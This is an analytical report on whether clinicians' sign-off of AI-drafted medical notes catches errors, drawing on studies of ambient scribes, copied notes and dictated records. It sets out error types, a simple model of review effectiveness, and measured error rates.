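# When human review of AI-drafted records becomes rubber-stamping

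## What is a signature on an AI-drafted record supposed to guarantee?

Hospitals and clinics now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft patients' medical records. One of the most widely adopted tools is the ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from the recording. Other tools draft discharge summaries, referral letters and replies to patients' messages. Hospitals rely on a clinician to read each draft, correct it and sign it. At sign-off, a named person accepts the draft as accurate and makes it official. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, reported that about 30% of physician practices used AI scribes, and cited one health system where more than 7,000 physicians used them in over 2.5 million consultations within 14 months.

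Having software draft a record and a person sign it is a sensible division of labour if the person catches the software's mistakes. Otherwise the sign-off is rubber-stamping, which leaves the record, errors included, much the same as if nobody had read it.

### Who relies on a clinical note

A clinical note is a clinician's account of what the patient reported, what the examination showed, what seems to be wrong and what should happen next. Kuhn, Basch and colleagues (2015) say in *Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century*, a position paper of the American College of Physicians, that the note's primary purpose is to support patient care through better communication. Doctors first kept notes to record what they had found and done, and to inform the next doctor. Over time the note also became a legal document, teaching material and the work product for which doctors get paid.

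The record therefore has readers with different needs. In focus groups for *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, nurses and other hospital staff said they used doctors' notes to learn the plan for the day and to talk with families, while some of the doctors who wrote them thought of them as billing documents or reminders to themselves. Patients read notes too, and about two-thirds of those in *OpenNotes After 7 Years* called them extremely important for remembering their care plans, preparing for visits and feeling in control. Insurers look for particular facts. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, including a neurosurgeon whose notes must show a certain number of weeks of physical therapy or similar treatment before an insurer will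 approve an operation. Kuhn and colleagues observe that courts trust an unaltered record from the time over what the doctor or patient later remembers.

Most of these readers were not in the room, so a nurse, a billing clerk or a judge usually cannot tell from the page that a dose is wrong or an allergy is invented. The patient might notice when reading the note later. Otherwise, the clinician who signs is often the last person who can compare the text with what happened.

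### Why the drafts exist

*Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 article on how to evaluate AI documentation, cites estimates that physicians spend about two hours on the electronic record for every hour of direct patient care, often working one to two hours into the evening. Nearly half of US physicians report symptoms of burnout. AI drafts are meant to reduce this workload, usually called documentation burden, on the theory that correcting a page takes less time than writing one. The gain so far looks modest. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the largest multisite study to date, an observational one that linked scribe adoption to 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time and no significant change in after-hours work. That saving already accounts for whatever checking those clinicians did, so in a day of sixteen visits, one more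 minute of checking per note would eliminate it.

### From the consulting room to the record

Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) describe a recorded visit in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*. The clinician asks everyone in the room for consent, presses a record button in a phone app and talks with the patient as usual. A draft is usually ready less than a minute after the clinician stops the recording. The software makes several conversions in that time, and Kuhn's central point is that each one works only from the output of the one before, so no step after the microphone has access to the visit itself.

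The audio contains only what people said within range of the microphone. It misses a patient pointing to the sore spot, a visible rash, and a doctor's unspoken reasoning. Several of the Irvine clinicians now say such things aloud so that the software can capture them, for instance by telling a patient that there seems to be a rash on the right arm. When a clinician forgets, the information is missing from everything produced from the recording, and the reviewer has only memory to check the draft against.

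Speech recognition then turns the audio into a transcript. The software picks words that fit both the sound and the patterns in its training data. When two people talk at once or someone mumbles, more than one reading may fit. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, sort the mistakes into deletions, substitutions and additions. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, note that systems frequently misrecognised or dropped "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only yes or no. They also report higher word error rates for Black patients than for white patients. A reviewer who has the audio can replay the passage, but one who has only the transcript may not be able to tell that a word is wrong.

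The software also has to work out who was speaking. It groups stretches of speech by voice and gives each group a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. If it gets a role wrong, the doctor's question about chest pain can become the patient's complaint of it, even when the words are transcribed correctly. Someone reading the transcript could often spot this from the surrounding lines, but the finished note doesn't include them.

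Next, a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation, writes the note from the transcript and formatting instructions. Some products may also give it parts of the patient's existing chart. This step takes judgement because much of a conversation does not belong in a note. The model may leave out something that mattered, add something nobody said, or keep a dose that the patient corrected two minutes later. It also filters out some transcript errors. Only about a fifth reached the notes in a simulated test by Anderson and colleagues, which Kuhn summarises. If a product displays the transcript, the reviewer can compare the note with it. Topaz and colleagues mention that Amazon's HealthScribe provides references back to the transcript.

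The clinician then reviews the draft against their memory of the visit, perhaps several patients later, and signs it. Whether they can also check the audio and transcript depends on the product. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for information governance staff, allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that deletion should be the norm at that point, unless the organisation has a clear reason to keep the material, such as monitoring how the tool performs. Deletion limits how much sensitive data organisations hold, but it also makes an error the signer missed much harder for anyone else to find.

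### The kinds of error

Mistakes from all these stages end up in the same tidy prose. The main types are these.

| Error | Meaning | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something that matters in the source is missing from the draft | The patient denied a symptom when asked, and the draft leaves the denial out | Guo and colleagues |
| Hallucination | Nothing in the source supports the statement | The note describes an examination that never took place | Topaz and colleagues |
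| Transcription error | The transcript differs from the spoken words | An instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day became at least ten minutes | O´Kane and colleagues |
| Speaker error | The words belong to, or concern, someone else | A spouse's transplant appears in the patient's own history | Guo and colleagues |
| Overstated certainty | The clinician's hedge disappears | "Possibly" becomes a definite diagnosis | Guo and colleagues |

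"Source" here means whatever the software made the draft from: the audio, the transcript or the earlier chart. The types overlap, and how some mistakes are classed depends on the source. O'Kane and colleagues class the facemask mistake as a hallucination because nobody said "ten minutes", which is right if the source is the audio. But a note that repeats "ten minutes" matches the transcript, so a reviewer who checks it against the transcript will pass it.

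Hallucinations can look like ordinary details in a note. Staff in the outpatient trial behind *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reported AI drafts containing drug allergies, blood pressures and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. Omissions may be even harder to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. A single wrong word can also matter. Topaz and colleagues recall a case in which older speech-recognition software changed "normal vascular flow" to "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure.

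### Responsibility, reading and catching errors

A signature on an AI-drafted record may serve three separate purposes: to establish who is responsible for the record, to attest that someone read it, and to ensure that its errors are caught. Achieving one of these is not evidence of achieving the others.

Responsibility is the easiest thing for a signature to guarantee, because a signature identifies who is responsible for the patient's care even if nobody has read the note. CGS's *Medicare Record Authentication* (2024), advice to doctors from a contractor for the US public insurer Medicare, explains that claims reviewers must be able to identify that person, and that a claim may be denied if the author is unclear.

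A signature guarantees more if it attests that the signer read the entry. CMS's *Revised Appendix A, “Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals”* (2009), from the federal agency that runs Medicare, told hospitals to make each author take a specific action to verify that an entry is accurate, and ruled out signatures on text that the signer could not yet see. Record software captures that someone signed, not whether they read the entry. HL7's *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1*, a draft technical standard, defines attesting an entry as approving it and applying a signature, and requires the system to show both author and attester where they differ. US rules for records regulated by the Food and Drug Administration are more explicit about what a signature is for. Under eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, an electronic signature must come with its meaning, such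 as review, approval, responsibility or authorship, but the rule does not cover ordinary clinic notes.

In practice, people file AI text that they have not fully read. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly for clinical documents. Those 56 said they checked an average of about 70% of outputs line by line before putting them into the record, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. These figures are self-reported, so the real share could well be lower. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, read and coded 74 official documents alone and found that they commonly treat AI text as a draft until a clinician authenticates it, but seldom specify how to check it or how long that should take.

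Even a reviewer who reads the whole record may catch few errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describe it as letting automated cues replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people who use imperfect decision-support software are least likely to catch its errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. A doctor finishing notes after a long clinic could easily meet all three conditions.

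Counting errors tests only whether review catches them. A full set of signatures establishes who is responsible, and a computer log might establish that someone opened the note, but the note could still contain the wrong dose.

### A test for rubber-stamping

Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain an error, and *c* the share of those faulty drafts that reviewers put right. If reviewers add no new errors of their own, the share of signed records that still contain one is

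*e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose that 30 of every 100 drafts contain an error, and that reviewers sign all 100 records however many errors they correct. If they correct 90% of the faulty drafts, 3 of the signed records are still wrong. If they correct 10%, 27 are wrong. If they correct none (*c* = 0), 30 are wrong, the same number as if the software had filed its drafts directly.

Rubber-stamping is sign-off with *c* near zero, regardless of the reviewer's effort or good faith. A conscientious doctor who reads every line but notices none of the errors makes the record no safer for the next reader than one who clicks "sign" immediately.

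Many experiments count individual errors instead of faulty drafts, and report a catch rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers find and correct. If each faulty draft has a single error, the catch rate equals *c*. If drafts have several, more records stay faulty than the catch rate suggests. Kuhn reports that Biro and colleagues found an average of 2.9 errors per note in simulated visits. If a draft has three errors and the reviewer catches each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of catching all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. A catch rate of 80% would therefore leave nearly half of such records with at least one error.

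The formula also separates the reviewer's work from the software's. A better scribe lowers *e*, which improves the signed records even if nobody reads them, so a low error rate after signing doesn't prove that review works. Evidence of that has to come from the differences between the drafts and the signed versions. Even heavy editing proves little, because clinicians may be changing things other than errors. The Irvine clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they edited partly to shorten notes, replace everyday words with medical terms and satisfy billing rules. A clinician can do all of that and still leave a wrong dose uncorrected.

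Measuring *c* is harder than defining it because it requires knowing which drafts were wrong. Researchers can keep the audio or transcript and compare it with both the draft and the signed note. They can also plant errors in drafts and check which ones remain in the signed notes. A clinic that deletes its recordings at sign-off can't use either method on notes it has already signed.

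## What did copied and dictated notes already show about signing text one did not write?

Clinicians were signing text they had not written long before large language models existed. They pasted passages from earlier notes into new ones, known as copy-forward, and used templates that insert test results or the wording of a normal examination. Many also dictated notes for software or a typist to transcribe. Dictation is the most useful precedent because researchers counted the errors in dictated notes just before and just after clinicians signed them.

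### How much of the record is copied

Record software from Epic, a large American supplier, logs whether an author typed, pasted or imported each character of a note. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) used that log to analyse 23,630 progress notes, the regular updates on a hospital patient's condition. The 460 writers were medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and hospital physicians at one academic centre. In a typical note, they had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%, according to a summary by ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation. Residents typed less and copied more than the other two groups, the researchers reported in a conference abstract, *How Original Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*.

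Copying also shows up as repetition. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes on nearly two million patients of the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Their program checked every run of ten consecutive words in each note and marked it as a duplicate if the same words had already appeared in that patient's record. It marked 50.1% of all the words. The method misses paraphrase, but it also catches stock phrases from shared templates.

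The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the collection began in January 2015 and the first year's notes had little earlier text to match. Who wrote the duplicated text matters more for sign-off. About 46% of it matched a note by somebody else, so roughly 23% of all the words in these records may have come from a colleague.

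Copied text can still be correct. A surgical history should read the same this month as last month, and Steinkamp and colleagues argue that copying is a rational way to keep lasting facts visible in a record that few people have time to read. They estimate that a doctor with ten patients in a day would have to read 691 notes, totaling more than 80 single-spaced pages, to read everything. Few will check a pasted paragraph against that much text. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of 143 dermatology residents in which 83% said they had copied another author's account of a patient's history without confirming that it was accurate.

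### Errors in copied text

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, looked for errors in copied passages in notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. By 2022, residents there were copying 56% of their progress notes and typing or dictating only 9%. One reviewer compared the copied parts of a random sample of that year's notes with orders, drug charts, imaging reports and specialists' advice from the 24 hours before the final edit.

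The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of 173 notes (86%). One note contained the phrase "no new imaging", carried forward from two days earlier, although the patient had had two imaging studies in the past day. Another listed quetiapine, an antipsychotic, as withheld by the team while the patient was still receiving it.

Whether copying caused these errors is less clear. About 61% were omissions, such as a plan that did not mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving, and a doctor typing a plan from scratch can make the same mistake. The reviewer masked the typed text, so there is no error rate for typing to compare with the 86%. Only outdated statements, 58 of the 521 errors, became more common as the copied share of a note rose, and that correlation was weak (0.22). Grattan and colleagues also did not assess how many of the errors mattered clinically. Whatever their origin, about three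 errors per note remained after a doctor had signed off.

### From copied text to harm

*Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) covers 190 missed, delayed or wrong diagnoses at two American health systems. The researchers found most of these errors by searching for patients who unexpectedly returned or were hospitalized within 14 days of a visit. Doctors then read the records to judge whether the clinician could have reached the right diagnosis at the original visit.

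In 14 of the 190 cases of diagnostic error (7.4%), the clinician had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. Copying mistakes contributed to the error in 5 of those 14 cases (35.7%), or 2.6% of the total. A later article from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, wrongly attributed more than 35% of all 190 errors to copying, nearly fourteen times the actual share.

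Five cases can't support a strong causal claim. The reviewers worked with hindsight, and when two of them classified the same cases, they agreed only moderately about what had gone wrong. Singh and colleagues do not report how often clinicians pasted old notes at visits where the diagnosis was right, so we cannot tell from their figures whether copying raises the risk of a missed diagnosis. However, 2.6% could be too low, because reviewers who have only the record may not recognise a copied finding that was false from the start.

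Tsou and colleagues reviewed 51 publications on copying and found only one other study that linked it to patients' outcomes. In that study, by Turchin and colleagues, patients with diabetes reached their blood-sugar targets sooner when doctors' notes recorded advice on diet and exercise in new wording. Advice repeated word for word from the previous note was not associated with improvement. A likely explanation is that the copied advice had often been given perfunctorily or not at all, which would make copying a sign of weaker care rather than its cause. Tsou and colleagues also examined 12 safety reports about copying, none of which described a serious event, and concluded that evidence of direct risk to patients "remains sparse".

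### An order that nobody placed

Case reports can trace an error from note to note, though they cannot show how common it is. AHRQ's *Copy and Paste* describes a 77-year-old woman with a history of pulmonary embolus, a blood clot in the lung, years earlier. She was admitted to a teaching hospital with diarrhoea and dehydration after chemotherapy. The last line of the admitting intern's note said that she would receive heparin injections to prevent clots, but nobody entered the order.

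The next day another team took over her care, and its intern pasted the first intern's plan into a new note. According to Tsou and colleagues, the line about heparin was then copied from note to note for five days, with each author presumably assuming that she was getting the drug. She never received it, and shortly after going home she developed a pulmonary embolus and had to return to hospital.

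The first intern's line was already misleading before anyone copied it, because nobody had followed it with an order. Copying then turned one unverified sentence into several days of apparently consistent documentation. Checking the drug chart would have exposed the problem, but nothing in the sentence gave readers a reason to check. It is uncertain whether heparin would have saved her, since it lowers the risk of clots without removing it.

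### Who removed the errors from dictated notes?

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. Speech-recognition software turned each recording into text. A medical transcriptionist then edited the text to correct errors and sent it back for the physician to review and sign.

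The researchers made their own transcript of every recording, replaying the audio at different speeds and checking unclear passages against the chart. They compared all three versions of each note with that transcript. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care, including through billing or a lawsuit.

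| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speech recognition | 7.4 | 8,161 | 468 | 138 of 217 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 461 | 41 | 32 of 217 |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 328 | 21 | 17 of 217 |

Between the raw text and the signed note, the number of errors fell by 7,833. The transcriptionists accounted for 7,700 of that fall, or 98%. Measured against what each group received, transcriptionists cut the errors by 94% and physicians by 29%. For clinically significant errors the reductions were 91% and 49%. (These are net figures, since a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them.)

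The last column gives a rough value for *c*, the share of faulty drafts that reviewers corrected. Physicians received 32 notes with a clinically significant error, and their review reduced that number to 17, so *c* was about 0.47. Their review fell well short of guaranteeing a correct note, but it was more than rubber-stamping. For the transcriptionists, *c* was about 0.77.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians. The transcriptionists worked first and could fix the obvious errors, such as "cereal" for "serial", so the physicians were left with those a trained listener had missed. The physicians also had less to work with than the transcriptionists, who had the audio and whose job was to correct the text. The typical physician signed about 23 hours after the text came back, and one note waited 146 days. Those figures don't measure time spent reading, but a physician who relies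 on memory will remember less by then.

Some physicians evidently did not read everything they signed. When transcriptionists cannmake out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A physician could notice the marks without remembering the consultation. Still, the physicians did not ignore the notes altogether, since they added information to 27% and changed the style of 33%.

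Other errors survived because they looked normal. One physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped the equivalent of "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The remaining words formed an ordinary instruction to give the opioid on a fixed schedule. The researchers' annotators, whose only task was to find errors, also missed some. When two of them independently marked the same 33 texts, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most disagreements concerned minor wording.

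Many hospitals have since moved to systems in which physicians dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves. This saves the transcriptionist's wages but removes the person who caught most of the errors. If the physicians in this study had received the raw text and corrected the same share of faulty notes, about 73 of the 217 signed notes would have contained a clinically significant error, instead of 17. They might have corrected a larger share, because raw speech recognition text contains many obvious mistakes, but they would also have had nearly 18 times as many errors to fix. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian study in which emergency clinicians who corrected their own dictation made 4.3 times as many errors as they did with a keyboard and took 18% longer.

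Raw error rates also vary widely between settings. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports published rates from 7.4% for general dictation to about 25% in mental health care and 71% in emergency notes. A physician without a transcriptionist can therefore have many more errors to catch than the physicians in Zhou's sample did. Clinicians who use an ambient scribe are usually in the same position, because no one else checks the draft before they sign it.

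### What doctors recorded and what observers saw

Invented examinations in ambient scribes' notes should be judged against how often they appear in doctors' own notes. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow emergency medicine residents at two teaching hospitals. The residents thought the research was about how they took histories and examined patients. Twelve took part, but three withdrew their data when they learned that the real subject was the accuracy of their notes, which left nine doctors and 180 patient visits.

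The researchers recorded the conversations, and observers ticked off each step of the examination on a checklist. The researchers then compared both with the final note, which the resident and a senior doctor had signed. Such notes include a review of systems, which covers possible symptoms in each part of the body. The recordings confirmed only 755 of the 1,961 systems that the notes listed as reviewed (38.5%). More than half of the notes contained a blanket statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without those statements, the confirmed share was 54.2%. For the physical examination, observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 checkable entries (53.2%).

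Not every unconfirmed entry is false. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed subtle steps, and they were not present for every contact with the patient. But among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm the abdominal or genital examination in 3 of 55 notes, compared with 27 of 33 for the ear, nose and throat examination. Random lapses by the observers would not produce that difference. The doctors seem to have examined what mattered for the complaint and used ready-made text for the rest, at a time when American payment rules rewarded longer documentation.

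The sample is small and comes from a single training programme, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But they give reason to doubt that the doctor-written note should be the gold standard in tests of AI drafts. A test that compares an AI draft with the doctor's note could penalise the draft for leaving out an examination that nobody performed. Such entries reached the record despite the senior doctor's signature. The confirmed share of the physical examination was 53.6% with a human scribe present and 52.8% without one, though the study was too small to settle whether scribes make a difference.

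### Marking, restricting and replacing copied text

The review by Tsou and colleagues came from a group of software suppliers, clinicians and safety specialists. In 2016 the group recommended that record systems make copied text easy to identify and show its source, and that hospitals train their staff and monitor copying. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, likewise advises them in *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs* to monitor compliance with their copying policies and take corrective action.

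This advice is reasonable, but it is based on safety reports, published guidance and expert judgement, not on trials showing that signed notes became more accurate. Marking copied text also has drawbacks. Several organisations told the group that the feature had slowed their systems significantly, and a note in several colours or fonts can be harder to read. Grattan and colleagues used Epic's highlighting to find the copied passages that contained the 521 errors, so having software that can identify copied text does not by itself prevent errors. Their study is not a fair test of marking, because they do not report whether the residents used the highlighting when they wrote or signed the notes.

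Slightly more evidence supports restricting copying, though it concerns a different outcome. Grattan and colleagues cite research in which a ban reduced hospital readmissions, but add that bans have not proved a lasting way to curb copying. Readmissions depend on much besides the notes, so a fall in them does not show that the notes contained fewer errors. Tsou and colleagues warn that clinicians who have to retype information may make more mistakes, and Steinkamp and colleagues expect that a ban would scatter important facts across more notes. Steinkamp and colleagues would prefer a shared document that several clinicians update, with a history of every change, but hospitals have not widely adopted such systems.

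Another approach is to give doctors less reason to copy. Kahn and colleagues, whose work Grattan's team discusses, reduced clutter in notes with a purpose-built template and training. Berdahl and colleagues suggest that insurers stop rewarding long notes. Shorter notes should be easier to check, but none of these results shows that signed notes contained fewer errors.

### How an AI draft differs

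The error most closely tied to copying is a statement that used to be true. Tsou and colleagues describe a comatose patient whose notes contained "postoperative day 2" every day for five and a half weeks. An ambient scribe writes a new note from each conversation, so it is unlikely to make this error unless it also draws on the old chart.

A new AI draft also lacks some of the clues that reveal errors in copied and dictated notes. Outdated copied text repeats earlier text and may contradict the paragraph above it. A simple program can find it by matching ten words at a time, but a detail invented by the AI has no earlier copy to match. Raw speech recognition often produces sentences that don't make sense, as when a patient "driving a Camry" became one "driving an Academy", while a language model usually writes a sentence that makes sense and fits the patient's complaint.

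AI drafts still omit clinical facts. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) had two language models, both since superseded, draft notes from five simulated ward rounds. Physicians divided each case into separate clinical facts and checked them against the transcript. On average, the drafts omitted 15.5% of the facts, got 7.2% partly wrong and added something wrong or unsupported in 2.6%. Omissions made up about 61% of the errors, the same share that Grattan's reviewer found in copied text at the same university. The two studies defined errors differently, so the match is probably a coincidence.

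Elsayed (2026) points out in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* that once a clinician signs an AI draft, its errors can spread by copy-forward like any others. Finding those errors before signing is different from what Zhou's transcriptionists did. Dictated text should match the recording almost word for word, so a transcriptionist can listen and correct line by line. An AI note condenses and rearranges a conversation, so a reviewer may have to search the whole conversation to check one sentence. To find an omission, they have to decide what the note should have contained.

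## What do AI drafts get wrong, and can a reader tell?

The share of AI drafts that contain an error (*e*) depends on the scribe and on what counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied both in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes, counted the errors in the resulting 565 notes, and then repeated part of the count with a looser definition of error.

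### A census of three commercial scribes

None of the 142 consultations involved real patients. Clinicians in British primary care talked to actors in 57 of them. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40, including 30 with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two of the products, which the researchers call Scribes B and C, received replayed audio. Scribe A received a transcript and produced two notes per consultation in different formats. None of the three had the patient's chart.

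A language model then searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one known kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose or an omission, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 errors and discarded those it rated unimportant, which left 5,898. Two AI reviewers from different developers compared each of these with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could find any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. One reviewer was the same model that had proposed the errors, but it rejected 90.6% of them, while the other reviewer rejected 81.3%.

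In the end, 618 findings remained. Many describe the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors. These affected 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Notes were faulty less often for the consultations the researchers wrote (17%) than for the British recordings (43%), so the difficulties deliberately written into the former did not inflate the total.

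The missing charts may well have inflated the error rate. The scribes invented names and sexes that a chart would have supplied, and they turned "yesterday" into a calendar date based on the day the researchers ran the recording. Without those two kinds of error the rate falls to 24.8%, because 37 of the 177 notes had only those errors. A scribe connected to the chart could have a higher or lower rate than that, since it might still make some of these errors or might avoid others too.

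The five largest groups of findings were these.

| Kind of error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 47 | 33 | The clinician advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
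| Spoken diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, and the note contained the advice but no diagnosis |
| Invented calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 | Pain that "started yesterday" began on August 9, 2026 |
| Patient's account recorded as an examination | 42 | 13 | 10 | A telephone consultation produced physical examination findings |

The missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A, and the invented dates came from Scribes B and C. A verified error appeared in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, compared with 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the scribes by these rates, since Scribe A never had to make out speech. When they excluded the invented identities and dates, Scribe B did slightly worse than Scribe C.

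Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI output, so they have a commercial interest in finding that scribes need evaluating. They used none of the company's products in the count, and they published their prompts, the models' verdicts and all 618 findings with supporting quotations from the transcripts. But they did not name the scribes or release the notes, so nobody else can recheck the figures for each product. Clinicians formally checked only 33 of the 618 findings. Fox, who designed the study, upheld 20 of 21 in a blind sample, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 of the others.

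### A physical examination by telephone

In one telephone consultation with a patient who had a rash, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Scribe C's note still has a physical examination section that describes the rash.

The description may be accurate, but it must have come from the patient's end of the call, because the clinician could not see the rash. Clinical notes separate the history, which is what the patient reports, from the examination, which is what the clinician observes, and later readers usually give the examination more weight. A doctor who sees the patient two days later might judge whether the rash has spread by comparing it with a finding that no clinician made.

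Fox and colleagues do not establish why the software does this. It probably had to fill an examination heading and used the closest material in the conversation, much as it supplied a name when none was audible. Fox and colleagues found the same kind of error in notes on ten consultations, from two of the three products. They cannot say how often it happens, because they had no reliable list of which other consultations were remote.

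The clinician who made the call should recognise the mistake at once if they read that section. A later reader has a clue only if the note says the consultation was by telephone. Even then, the reader may be used to seeing examination findings of doubtful origin. In the study by Berdahl and colleagues, observers could confirm only about half of the examination entries in doctors' own notes.

Some errors of this kind could be dangerous. Another draft turned a general point about meningitis into a finding that the patient's rash did not fade under pressure, which is a warning sign of the disease. The patient's rash did fade. The independent clinician called this a genuine and critical error, but the AI reviewers had rejected the reported error, so it is not among the 618.

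### Why published error rates disagree

To find out how much such rejections matter, Fox and colleagues had the harsher of the two AI reviewers rejudge 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of the notes under a different instruction. Originally, the model had to reject any suspected error that could pass as paraphrase, normal convention, justified inference or a clinically unimportant point, and any it was uncertain about. Under the new instruction, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

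| Who judged, and how strictly | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreak, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

For these notes, *e* could be 0.28 or 0.97, depending on a few sentences of instruction and on the choice of model. Under the same strict wording, the more lenient model found errors in twice as many notes as the other. A supplier that advertises a low error rate may have a better scribe or a more lenient reviewer, and a buyer cannot tell which without seeing how the supplier counted errors.

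Neither extreme is the true rate. The strict rate is probably lower than the rate of errors clinicians would want corrected. The two clinicians also saw 13 errors that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 genuine. That is a small sample, and the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they were shown. Clinicians' judgments are not a firm standard either. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

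The standard also changes which errors seem most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in the census, but between 54% and 86% of errors in three earlier audits by human reviewers. One reason is that the AI reviewers upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. Reviewers can check a suspected fabrication against the transcript, but to confirm an omission they must also decide whether the fact belonged in the note. The AI reviewers also rejected a suspected omission if the fact appeared anywhere in the note, even under a heading where nobody would look for it, which explained 10 of 40 rejected omissions in a follow-up check. The results are closer when counted by note. In the census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission, and doctors in a pilot at the University of California, Davis reported omissions in 18% of theirs.

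Rates can also look very different depending on whether they count sentences or notes. Asgari and colleagues, whom Fox's team cites, found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in AI notes. If a note has 25 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that the note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853²⁵, or about 31%, close to one note in three.

### What people found in simulated and real visits

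*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) describes an older test at MedStar Health, an American hospital group. The team turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a resident read the doctor's while one of two commercial AI scribes listened. Two residents read each script with each product, producing 44 notes. The residents then marked the errors in the drafts, and two reviewers sorted the errors by type.

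Of the 44 notes, 31 (70%) contained errors, with 127 errors in total. The average was 2.9 errors per note, or about 4.1 excluding the 13 notes without errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would fully correct about 41% of notes with four errors, compared with the 51% calculated earlier for notes with three.

The two AI scribes made nearly the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but of different kinds. Omissions made up 83% of the first scribe's errors and 54% of the second's, while irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% and 25%. So a clinician who has learned where one scribe tends to fail may look in the wrong places after the hospital changes supplier.

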